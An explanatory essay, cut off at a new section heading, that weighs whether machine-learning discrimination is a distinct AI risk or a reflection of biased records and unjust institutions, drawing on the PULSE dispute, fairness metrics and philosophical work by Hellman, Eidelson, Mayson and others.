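# Whether discrimination is a primary AI risk or a symptom of social data

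## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Employers, lenders, police forces, welfare agencies and hospitals use machine-learning systems to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, where to patrol and whom to treat. These systems find statistical patterns in past records and apply them to new people. Many of them produce worse results for some social groups than for others. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether discrimination is a danger of the technology itself or a symptom of the society that produced the records. If it is a symptom, most of the remedy lies outside the technology.

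### The exchange of June 2020

A much-cited argument on the subject took place on Twitter in June 2020. A user had fed a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into PULSE, a Duke University tool that turns low-resolution pictures of faces into sharp ones, and got back a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

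LeCun denied having made that reduction. In posts that The Gradient collected, he listed five causes of societal bias in such systems: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. But he also said that modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, where engineers once designed them by hand, and that this "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias."

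The critics did not all have the same complaint. Some made a technical point. The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi, for example, argued that even a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if its training minimised average error. Gebru's objection was broader. VentureBeat quoted the message of a tutorial she had given that month: "Fairness is about society as well." Someone could accept all of LeCun's account of the Obama picture and still agree with Gebru about the harm.

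*PULSE* (2020), by Menon, Damian and colleagues, describes a program that searches through the faces a separate image generator, StyleGAN, can produce until it finds one that shrinks down to the blurred input. The program does not recover lost detail. Very many faces match the input, so the result depends both on which faces the generator produces readily and on how the search moves among them. To tell these causes apart, Menon and colleagues changed the radius of the region searched and restarted the search from random points. They saw no effect from either change and concluded that StyleGAN yields white faces much more often than others. However, in The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann reported getting more varied faces from the same generator and the same blurred image of Obama by starting the search in different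 places, but also warned against judging an algorithm on a few samples.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested the matter on pets. With a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. Their explanation needs a line of arithmetic. Suppose a blurred image is never more than twice as probable if the animal was a cat as if it was a dog. With four dogs to every cat, the chance that the animal was a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A program that always returns the likeliest answer will return a dog every time, and a minority of one in five vanishes from the output. Jalal and colleagues' own method draws at random from the possible originals in proportion to their probability, and on the same skewed data it made roughly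 as many errors in one direction as in the other. (Even that is equal treatment in only one sense. Where dogs outnumber cats four to one, equal counts of errors leave each cat with four times the risk.)

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) properly tested LeCun's thought experiment of giving the same system different data. They trained five sharpening methods twice, once on a set of faces that was more than 80% white and once on a set balanced across seven racial categories. They then scored how unevenly each method preserved the race of the person pictured, with zero meaning perfectly even.

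| Method | Skewed training faces | Balanced training faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Denoising diffusion restoration | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Jalal and colleagues' random drawing | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Balanced data helped every method, some of them greatly, although the balanced set was also about four times larger, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. But scores on the same skewed data ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 depending on the method, and PULSE did worst of the five on the balanced data. When given images too blurred to show any sign of race, PULSE trained on the balanced data produced no white faces, and a classifier labelled almost all the faces it produced Southeast Asian or Latino. LeCun was right that the data mattered a great deal, but that does not mean the same system would have been fair with better data.

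### How a predictive system is built

Most of the disputed systems predict something about a person rather than draw faces, but they involve the same kind of choices. A company that wants software to rank job applicants, for example, faces such choices.

A company building a hiring model must first turn a vague aim, hiring good employees, into a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. If the label is the score managers gave past employees, the model learns any prejudice the managers had. Sales closed might look more objective, but customers may respond better to some salespeople for reasons unrelated to skill. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the label the most delicate choice, because a flaw in it is certain to make predictions diverge from what the company meant to measure.

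If few women have worked at the company, the training data give the model few examples from which to learn what predicts success among women. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019). They distinguish it from historical bias, which comes from the world as it is and would remain even if the sampling were perfect. Deleting the "sex" column doesn't solve much of the problem, because another recorded variable can stand in for sex as a proxy. The age at which someone began programming, for example, correlates with sex. But it may also predict skill fairly well, so the company cannot simply remove every proxy.

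In training, the program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the past records as closely as possible, usually on average. A low average error can hide a high error rate in a smaller group. If a model has a 2% error rate for 900 applicants from a majority group and a 32% error rate for 100 from a minority, it makes 18 mistakes in the first group and 32 in the second, but its overall error rate is 5%. A single model for everyone can also fail because the same fact means different things in different groups. Barocas and colleagues give the example of software that detects fake accounts by flagging unusual names, which wrongly flags people from cultures where unique names are normal.

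The finished model gives each applicant a score, and someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the company offers an interview. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the model wrongly predicts will have the outcome, and a false negative is a person it wrongly predicts will not. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Who is harmed depends on the setting. In hiring, a false negative is a capable applicant who gets no interview, while in a bail hearing, a false positive is a defendant who would not have committed a crime but whom a court may detain as a likely reoffender.

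Groups may also differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome in question. Fair machine learning is the research field that treats fairness as a measurable property of a model. Two of its standards are calibration within groups, which means that a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in every group, and error-rate balance, which means that false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups. These two standards generally conflict when base rates differ.

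Finally, the company uses the model, perhaps for jobs or countries its builders never had in mind. Using the model also changes the next round of data, because the company never learns how the people it turned away would have performed.

### Disparity, discrimination and bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whether or not it is wrong. Discrimination is treatment or outcomes that wrongly disadvantage people as members of a social group, so calling a disparity discrimination requires an argument that it is wrong. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on efficiency and cost. Barocas and colleagues say that whether this disparity is discrimination depends on whether it is justified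 and whether it is harmful, and that the harm depends on the history of segregation that shaped those neighbourhoods. They remark that there would have been no similar outcry if Amazon had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

US law also distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that burdens a group without adequate justification. The complaint about Amazon's map resembles a disparate impact claim, since Amazon says race was not an explicit factor.

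"Bias" is the most ambiguous word in the dispute. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value on average. Delivery estimates that are always a few hours too early are biased in this sense, though they don't affect anyone's rights. Machine-learning researchers also speak of inductive bias, the assumptions that let a method generalise beyond its examples, and LeCun had to explain during the dispute that this was not the sense intended. Bias in the moral sense is a systematic and unfair slant against some people. Neither statistical nor moral bias implies the other. For example, a model could predict managers' ratings of women without statistical bias and still reproduce the managers' prejudice.

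Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) was an early attempt to classify bias, in the moral sense, by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, as when software reproduces a manager's prejudice. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, such as a screen too small to show the user every option. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the real users differ from those the designers expected. For example, people who cannot read may have to use a system with written instructions.

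These categories are still useful, but they overlap. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, applies them to Street Bump, a Boston smartphone app that detected potholes from the jolts of a moving car. The app sent more reports from wealthier districts because more people there owned smartphones. The inequality in ownership was a preexisting bias, the dependence on certain phones was technical, and the mismatch with the city's actual residents was emergent. Stinson proposes asking separately where in the system the bias is located and who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

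A case from Toronto shows why it helps to separate where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classes in alphabetical order and then were late hiring teachers. Children at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and those whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. The bias lay in the combination of the sorting rule and the teacher shortage. The records were accurate, so there was no error in the data to fix. Stinson is less sure about responsibility, because nobody intended the result and it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen it, which would make them negligent. Stinson once saw the same rule fill an exam hall almost entirely with Asian students, but nobody was worse off because the hall was as good as the others.

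### Two senses of "primary"

When people ask whether discrimination is a primary AI risk, they may be asking about cause, meaning whether the disparity originates in the system or in the society and records behind it. LeCun used "primary" in this sense. The question may instead be about priority, meaning whether discrimination by automated systems deserves its own tests, duties and regulators. LeCun touched on this too when he said that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper.

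Answering the causal question does not settle the other one. A hiring model that adds nothing to the prejudice in its records might still need its own audit if it applies that prejudice to far more people than any one manager could. Stinson mentions automatic soap dispensers that work poorly for people with dark skin because they rely on light bouncing back from the hand. The device itself causes this disparity, but ordinary product testing and existing discrimination law might be enough to deal with it.

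Three positions recur in the debate, each with a different pair of answers to the two questions. The reflection view holds that models pass on differences that already exist in the world or in records of it, rather than creating them. The structural view holds that unfair outputs are a symptom of unjust institutions, and that adjusting the model cannot fix those institutions. The distinct-risk view holds that automated systems add enough discrimination, or change its character enough, to need their own safeguards.

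## The view that models report differences already in the world

People who hold the reflection view agree that models pass on existing differences and do not create them, but they disagree about whether the records that models learn from are accurate. Some think they are. In their view, if a lender's files show that one group defaults on loans more often than another, it does, and a model that predicted equal default rates would be wrong. Others, including LeCun in his remarks about PULSE, think the records are distorted or cover some people much better than others, and that the model reproduces these faults. The same person may think that records of loan defaults are accurate and that records of arrests are faulty.

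The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), calls an injustice "accuracy-affecting" if it makes data wrong. Examples include prejudiced managers' ratings and arrest figures that overstate any difference in crime because police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. An injustice is "nonaccuracy-affecting" if it changes people's lives and the data record the result correctly. If racial discrimination keeps Black workers in low-paid jobs, for example, figures showing that they earn less are accurate. Hellman expects inaccurate data to become less of a problem as collection improves, which would leave accurate records of injustice as the lasting difficulty.

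### The argument from accurate records

The accurate-records version has the more surprising conclusion, which is that a disparity in a model's output may need no correction at all. The argument has three premises:

1. The differences between groups in the records match real differences between the groups.
2. The model predicts those differences accurately.
3. Acting on an accurate prediction wrongs nobody.

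On this view, using the model does no further wrong, and forcing its outputs to be equal would only make them less accurate. US federal officials have used a similar argument against state laws on algorithmic discrimination.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, rejects the conclusion but makes a good case that the predictions are often accurate. If race affects people's access to money, schools and jobs, it will also affect how often they repay loans or stay out of prison. An algorithm that was no more pessimistic about disadvantaged people would have to be distorted, unless the supposed disadvantage was not really one. Eidelson extends the point to mistakes. Disadvantaged people who would in fact repay a loan still tend to share features, such as a low income, with people who would not, so even a good algorithm will wrongly reject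 more of them. (He adds that some of the observed disparity surely does come from biased data.)

Some philosophers treat accuracy of this kind as a requirement of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Benjamin Eva holds that a group's average risk score should match its base rate. If 30% of one group and 20% of another reoffend, their average scores should be 30% and 20%, and giving both groups an average of 25% would be unfair. Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks for people in different groups.

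The encyclopedia counters Eva with Frederick Schauer's point that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. For example, airports scan everyone's bags, although some travellers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden. Lily Hu objects to Hedden that people belong to many groups at once. A score calibrated for men and women will not be calibrated for every other group those men and women belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate.

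### Whether recorded differences are real

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why no dataset, however large, can show whether recorded differences match real ones. The paper distinguishes the traits a decision-maker would like to know about, which it calls the construct space, from the measurements the decision-maker has, which it calls the observed space. A university may want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but nobody can observe grit directly, so the university has to use something like a questionnaire score. An algorithm works only from the observed space, so anyone who wants to prove that its decisions are fair has to assume something about the construct space.

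The accurate-records version of this view depends on the assumption that measurement roughly preserves how far apart people are ("what you see is what you get"). The distance between two people's measurements differs from their true distance, in the respects that matter, by at most some small number ε. Two equally able applicants will therefore get nearly equal scores, whichever groups they come from. Another possible assumption is that the true traits have nearly the same distribution in every group ("we're all equal"), so any large gap between the groups' scores comes from the measurement.

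A made-up example shows why arrest data cannot show which of these assumptions is right. Last year police arrested 4% of the adults in one district for drug possession, and 2% in another. Perhaps 20% of adults in the first district and 10% in the second committed the offence, and police caught one offender in five in both places. Or perhaps 10% committed it in each district, and police caught two in five in the first and one in five in the second. Both explanations fit the same records, so collecting more arrest records will not show which is true. Testing a model's forecasts will not either, because the test compares the forecasts with later arrests by the same police, and a model could pass every such test while being badly wrong about crime.

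Evidence from outside the dataset can help. A survey of residents' own drug use might support one explanation over the other, though this assumes that people in both districts answer equally honestly. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American test takers, which makes "what you see is what you get" harder to defend for SAT scores.

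The choice also depends partly on values, however. A university that wants the best-prepared eighteen-year-olds and one that wants the greatest innate potential are trying to measure different constructs, and the same exam could measure one well and the other poorly. Some people also adopt "we're all equal" without believing it literally. They accept, for example, that bad schools have left one group less prepared, but think a university should disregard differences outside the applicants' control.

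Each assumption justifies a different kind of algorithm. If measurements are faithful, an algorithm is fair when it makes similar decisions about people with similar measurements. Even then, yes-or-no decisions are a problem, because two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the groups are truly equal, an algorithm avoids discrimination when each group gets the same distribution of decisions.

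Friedler and colleagues also consider a case in which a real gap exists and the measurements exaggerate it. Suppose one group is better prepared by 50 points, but a flawed exam shows a gap of 100. Treating similar scores alike leaves the 50 false points in place, which disadvantages the less prepared group. Equalising the groups also erases the 50 real points, so the better prepared group loses an advantage it actually has. Finding the right correction requires knowing how much of the gap is real.

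None of this refutes the accurate-records version, but its defenders have to argue for its first premise case by case. Critics who assume the groups are equal have to argue for that assumption in the same way.

### How accurate selection can widen a gap

Even if the records are right and the model is well calibrated, the decisions people make with it may show a larger disparity than exists in the world. Eidelson points out that disadvantaged people will usually make up a smaller share of those who look likely to succeed than of those who actually would.

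A hypothetical employer can see only whether applicants have strong or weak records. In every group, 80% of applicants with strong records would do well in the job, as would 20% of those with weak records. The employer hires everyone with a strong record.

| | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with strong records | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants with weak records | 50 | 80 |
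| Applicants who would do well | 50 | 32 |
| Applicants hired | 50 | 20 |

The worse-off group makes up 39% of the people who would do well but only 29% of the people hired. The employer treated equal records equally, and the predictions were as accurate as the records allowed. The extra disparity comes from combining crude information with a threshold, and a human manager with the same information and threshold would have produced it too. So a model's scores may reflect the world correctly even when hiring the top scorers exaggerates the difference between groups.

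### Whether an accurate prediction can wrong someone

Hellman mainly argues against the premise that acting on an accurate prediction wrongs nobody. In her leading example, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, even if they leave their abusers, so a life insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more. The insurer's estimate is correct, but Hellman thinks the insurer has a moral reason not to charge the higher price, because it would be using the abuse Amy has already suffered as a reason to harm her financially as well.

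Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A decision compounds an earlier injustice only if it worsens the harm of that injustice and the decision-maker acts because of the injustice or its immediate effects. In another of her examples, an entrepreneur opens a business near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. This worsens the harm of the robbery, but it compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting difficulties were a reason for opening there.

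The words "or its immediate effects" make the idea broad. Aliyah went to a school that was poor because of an unjust distribution of resources, and she lacks skills that employers want. Hellman counts an employer's rejection of her as compounding even though the employer cares only about her skills. Darnell earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender who worries about relying on income might use machine learning to find other predictors of repayment. But credit history, health and marital status may all be effects of the same discrimination, so using them instead of income might not help him.

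Hellman's principle is only that compounding an injustice counts against a decision, and other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if his behaviour stems from abuse he suffered himself. Hellman concedes that in hiring, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of their competitors. Decision-makers also can't usually be certain that injustice caused a correlation, but Hellman thinks good evidence is enough, and that the moral reason weakens as the evidence does.

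Eidelson agrees that accurate decisions can be objectionable but doubts that Hellman has found the reason. He argues that part of the unease about Amy comes from making life worse for someone already badly off through no fault of her own, a concern that would apply equally to someone whose risk came from bad luck. Another part comes from what the insurer's conduct expresses, because an insurer that treats abuse as one more variable to price can seem to find abuse acceptable.

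Eidelson imagines a state that uses a personality test for violent tendencies when deciding which prisoners to release early, to show what is left of Hellman's principle without these concerns. Childhood abuse has made one prisoner more prone to violence, and he does badly on the test. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for their circumstances. By the same reasoning, an employer does not wrong Aliyah by wanting skilled staff.

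Hellman replied that compounding injustice is wrong whatever it expresses, and that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarises the argument of the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who also thinks something else explains Hellman's cases. He proposes a duty not to do further harm to people whom injustice has already left worse off, and perhaps a duty to avoid becoming complicit in injustice.

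Eidelson objects to accurate selection because of its future effects. When good jobs go mostly to one race or sex, he argues, the pattern reinforces stereotypes and limits people's opportunities, and choosing the candidates with the best prospects keeps it going. This would be true even if an all-knowing employer picked the people who would perform best. But the same concern is sometimes a reason to leave a disparity alone. For example, if relaxing a bank's lending rules led many new Black borrowers into default and foreclosure, the stricter rules might do more to reduce inequality.

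If Hellman, Eidelson or Lippert-Rasmussen is right, acting on an accurate prediction can still wrong someone. But their objections don't establish a wrong specific to AI, because none of them requires a machine to make the prediction. Eidelson describes the problem he has in mind as "not really about algorithms or even about predictions." According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, Hellman said in a 2020 talk that "what is new is the scope of these problems." Someone could argue that this scope justifies separate rules for automated decisions, but that would be an argument about how much priority the problems deserve, not about what causes them.

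### Crime history and camera footage

Eidelson argued that the personality test would be equally useful without the injustice. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) turn a similar thought into a general test. They begin with two imaginary police systems. One uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, the system scans footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the area.

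In a city where segregation and disinvestment have concentrated violent crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send police to much the same streets, and innocent residents there bear most of the needless stops and mistaken arrests. Loi and colleagues still think the forecasting system is less fair, and they expect readers to share that intuition.

They argue that Hellman's principle cannot explain the difference, because both systems add to the burdens that past injustice has placed on these neighbourhoods. Error rates do not explain it either, because the intuition would remain even if the city demanded stronger evidence from the forecasting system before sending a patrol, so that its false positive rate matched that of the cameras. Prediction itself cannot be the problem, since it is reasonable for police to plan extra patrols for a large public event.

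Loi and colleagues argue that crime records predict future crime only because of structural injustice, meaning social processes that put large groups of people at risk of domination or deprivation, whereas footage would help to identify an offender in any society. To apply their test, one first works out why a piece of evidence is informative about an outcome, and whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, one imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether the evidence would still be informative there. If it would not, the evidence fails the test, and they urge greater caution about using it to punish or restrain people.

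In their account, redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, led to segregation, underfunded schools and concentrated poverty, which in turn led to crime. Without redlining and segregation, they think, past crime locations would be a poor guide to future ones. But records of pickpocketing at a busy railway station pass the test, because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too. Whether crime records pass can therefore depend on where the crimes happened.

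One objection is that nobody knows what a society without segregation would be like. Loi and colleagues reply that some cases are clear enough. Eyewitnesses in a just society would still see suspects running away, but a postcode would probably no longer predict who repays loans. A more radical objection draws on Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that it makes no sense to imagine changing someone's race while holding everything else fixed, because race is bound up with where people live, study and work. Removing segregation from history might likewise change so much that no comparison is possible. Loi and colleagues answer that many mechanisms, such as the optics of a camera or the way a body processes a drug, do not depend on segregation.

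That answer works well for cameras and drugs, but less well for human behaviour. Eidelson says that criminal history would "surely" still predict reoffending if no injustice lay behind it. Loi and colleagues think the link could well disappear, both because injustice creates many of the pressures that lead people to reoffend and because arrest and conviction records reflect discriminatory policing. The disagreement matters in practice because risk-scoring tools such as COMPAS use past arrests. Eidelson's position seems safer if he means only that some link would remain, since people would differ in impulsiveness in any society, but that link might be much weaker.

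Much evidence would probably be less informative without injustice but still of some use, so a pass-or-fail test suits it badly. Crime records fail Loi and colleagues' test because their predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. By that standard, most facts about a person's income, health or schooling would also fail when used to predict some outcomes.

The result also depends on which injustice one imagines away. If one removes the wider inequality between men and women but leaves some violent partners, a history of abuse would still predict an early death, so the insurer's evidence about Amy would pass the test. If one removes the violence as well, nobody would have a history of abuse for the insurer to use. Aliyah's lack of skills passes more easily, since employers would care about skills in a just society, so in her case the test supports Eidelson's view over Hellman's.

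### What each version recommends

Someone who accepts the accurate-records version in full will at most try to make a model's outputs more accurate. Greater accuracy can reduce a disparity. In the hiring example above, a perfect predictor would have led the employer to hire 32 people from the worse-off group instead of 20, and still 50 from the better-off group. The real gap between the groups would have remained.

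Even a correct prediction does not determine how it should be used. Eidelson cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues arguing that a decision-maker who cares about the mix of people selected should keep the best available prediction and change how it is used, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups.

Loi and colleagues give a medical example of the same separation. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that patients with unstable housing will benefit less from a scarce drug, because they have trouble storing it and getting to appointments. A hospital could refuse them the drug, or provide it along with transport and help with housing. The evidence fails the test, since unstable housing would not predict poor results in a fairer world. Loi and colleagues see this as a reason not to refuse treatment and an additional reason to offer the help. They treat crime records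 the same way, and suggest that a city could use them to decide where to improve street lighting or pay for community mediation.

However, if type 2 diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, transport and housing will not change that, even if injustice helped cause the patient's diabetes. The evidence then passes the test, and Loi and colleagues would direct the remedy at the causes of diabetes.

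In the faulty-records version, the solution is to repair the data, which is much easier for some faults than for others. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* compares AI to a mirror of its training data and gives the example of speech recognition trained mostly on audiobooks, which may struggle with accents, dialects and speech impediments. Recordings of a wider range of speakers would be a natural remedy. But more data will not help if the measurement is at fault, since extra arrest records from the same police would contain the same distortion.

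Anyone who corrects distorted records must decide what accurate records would look like, which requires an assumption about people's true traits (the "construct space"). Friedler and colleagues observe that several methods alter the data before training, and in effect try to reconstruct those traits on the assumption that the groups are equal. If that assumption is false, the correction introduces an error.

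Neither better accuracy nor better data would lower Amy's insurance premium, because the prediction about her is already correct. Hellman hopes that researchers will look for predictors that past injustice has not shaped, though Darnell's case suggests these may be hard to find. In Amy's case, Hellman suggests that insurers spread the cost across all their customers. A single insurer that did this would probably lose business to competitors, so Hellman thinks it may take a law, like those many US states have passed, to stop insurers from using abuse to set premiums.

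## The view that the fault lies in unjust institutions

Like the reflection view, the structural view treats a model's unequal outputs as a symptom of something outside the model. Someone who trusts the records may see nothing to correct, but supporters of the structural view see evidence that police forces, schools or housing markets have treated people unjustly, and they think those institutions need to change.

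### Prediction as a mirror

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), makes this argument about the risk scores that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Any prediction assumes that past patterns will continue. If an event has happened more often to Black people than to white people, any competent forecast will show the same difference, whether it comes from a program or from a judge relying on experience. Mayson compares the program's prediction to a precise mirror and the judge's to a cloudy one. In her view, the software made an existing inequality in these predictions much easier to see.

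Most of the tools forecast arrests rather than crimes, because nobody has a full record of who committed crimes. In 2017, US police made arrests for fewer than half of the violent offences they recorded and fewer than a fifth of the property offences. The arrest rate for Black Americans was at least twice the white rate in every category except a few alcohol offences, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. Policing explains some of these gaps. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, for example, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Other gaps may reflect real differences in offending, which Mayson attributes to segregation and lack of opportunity rather than anything innate.

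Mayson thinks the two cases need different responses. If arrests are a distorted record of crime and nobody knows the size of the distortion, courts should stop basing forecasts on them, including the forecasts that judges make in their heads. If the records are accurate, the disparity is real and no adjustment to the scores will remove it. (Her mirror may make predictions look more alike than they are. As Loi and colleagues argue, some evidence depends on past injustice much more than other evidence does.)

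### Why Mayson rejects the usual fixes

Mayson thinks the common proposal to remove race, and anything closely correlated with it, from a model's inputs can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When she was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were no sign of danger. Three arrests on a white man's record were unusual and much more worrying. A program that ignores race treats the two men as equally risky, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. If the program could weigh arrests differently by race, it would be more accurate and Black defendants' scores would fall. But if an event really is more common in one group, no choice of inputs can equalise the predictions without making them much less accurate.

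Others want to adjust the outputs. In a study Mayson cites, the criminologist Richard Berk altered juvenile-justice data so that a program forecast arrests for violence at the same rate for Black and white juveniles. The program then missed 98% of the later violent-crime arrests of Black juveniles and 92% of those of white juveniles. Most violence occurs between people of the same race, so Mayson expects Black victims to suffer a disproportionate share of the harm from such misses.

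Mayson also has a more philosophical objection to equalising error rates. Doing so might mean calling white defendants high risk at a 15% chance of rearrest and Black defendants only at 25%. Someone with a 20% chance would then count as high risk if white but not if Black. She calls the underlying idea incoherent because it demands equal treatment for people who will have the same outcome, which nobody knows when the court decides. This is a good objection to using error rates to set scores, but it has less force against using them afterwards to check which group suffered more from the mistakes.

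In 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organisations took a third position and urged courts not to use pretrial risk scores at all. Mayson replies that judges without scores still make predictions, mostly from the same criminal history, but add their own prejudices and use no formula that anyone can inspect. She concedes that the evidence that software is more accurate is "not watertight." She also accepts that software can carry undeserved scientific authority and can do damage on a much larger scale than one judge. Supporters of the distinct-risk view build on her point about scale.

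### Answering risk with help

Mayson would keep measuring risk as accurately as possible but change what happens to people with high scores. Courts punish people for acts they are to blame for, but a risk score only estimates what may happen, so it gives a court no reason to make anyone suffer. If the risk comes largely from disadvantage, locking the person up adds to that disadvantage. She proposes that courts normally respond with help, such as housing, drug treatment, job training or the return of a suspended driving licence, and detain only the few people who pose an acute threat.

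Mayson's main example is a federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania for people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Participants meet regularly with a judge, who asks how the court can help. Law students deal with their old traffic fines, and one partner organisation employs them to restore abandoned houses. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. Mayson once volunteered there, and the figures come from the judges' own annual report. Participants may have been more motivated than the comparison group from the start, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

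Mayson warns that such schemes can go wrong. Under "focused deterrence," police are supposed to offer social support to the people most likely to be involved in violence, while threatening them with tougher punishment for minor offences. She says that in practice the support tends to disappear.

Using the tool to offer help would also change which errors matter. A false positive would be less harmful, because it would mean offering someone help they did not need, but a false negative would leave someone without help they did need. The disparity between groups would remain, and some of its burden would move to people the tool wrongly scored as low risk.

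### Drawing the boundary too narrowly

Mayson is mainly concerned with how courts use predictions. Other critics think fair machine learning itself rests on mistaken assumptions. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues blame the field's habit of abstraction, which means describing a program by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. They argue that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as criminal justice or employment, and that a tool inside one cannot be fair by itself.

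Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each racial group. Judges follow every recommendation for white defendants but override a quarter of them for Black defendants, and they detain everyone else. Courts then release 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, although the tool passed its fairness test. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky. Mayson cites Megan Stevenson's finding that, after the state introduced pretrial risk scores, judges in rural, largely white counties responded to them differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents. White defendants benefited more from the change.

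Programmers also value code they can reuse, but Selbst and colleagues think a system that is fair in one setting is rarely fair in another. They describe French engineers whose light bulbs and generators failed in West Africa, partly because nobody had considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. Likewise, a tool that works fairly in one court may fail in another with different judges and local concerns.

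To meet this criticism, researchers would have to test the tool together with at least some of the people and rules around it. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everything would remove the benefits of abstraction, and they do not ask anyone to give up mathematics. If researchers include judges' decisions in the test, they can apply the usual measures of disparity to who actually goes to jail. The criticism is therefore a much stronger reason to measure different things than to stop measuring. Some technical researchers have already moved in this direction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a doctoral thesis, argues for changing a system's inputs, mechanisms and patterns of connection as well as its final outputs.

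### Comparing the world with an ideal

Even with a wider boundary, researchers must still decide what to look for inside it. They typically describe a fair world, for example one in which race makes no difference to who gets a loan. Then they turn that description into a formula and adjust the model until the gap measured by the formula shrinks. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) see this approach as a small-scale version of what political philosophers call ideal theory, with the same weaknesses.

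The ideal may leave out important wrongs. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts, passes a test of equal treatment between groups but violates the prisoners' rights. A test that covers only race and sex would also miss an employer who marks down heavier workers for no good reason.

The size of a gap is also a poor guide to closing it. If a bank approves 60% of applications from one group and 40% from another, the cause might be a prejudiced loan officer, missing credit histories, or low wages that result from discrimination by employers. A lower threshold for the second group would close the gap in each case. But the bank might do better to replace the officer or to accept rent payments as evidence of reliability, and it could do little about the wages. Ideal theory often assumes that everyone does their duty, so it doesn't settle how much a lender should do when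 employers have failed in theirs.

Fazelpour and Lipton want researchers to begin with people's actual complaints, find out what caused the problem, and ask who is able and obliged to fix it. They would still use ideals, but would treat them as hypotheses about what might help and revise them if the results are poor.

The philosopher Otto Sahlgren examines this charge in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024). Philosophers have never agreed on what separates ideal from nonideal theory, and Sahlgren describes six things that a "nonideal" approach to fair machine learning might mean. Three change how researchers specify or use ideals, and the other three start from more realistic assumptions, such as that many people will not do what justice requires. Sahlgren argues that these approaches and the standard one answer different questions and can complement each other.

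That seems right. The complaint about the parole judge itself appeals to an ideal, the right to a proper hearing, so the problem there is that the field's ideal is too narrow. A measured gap can also prompt someone to look for its cause.

### Treating race as a separate attribute

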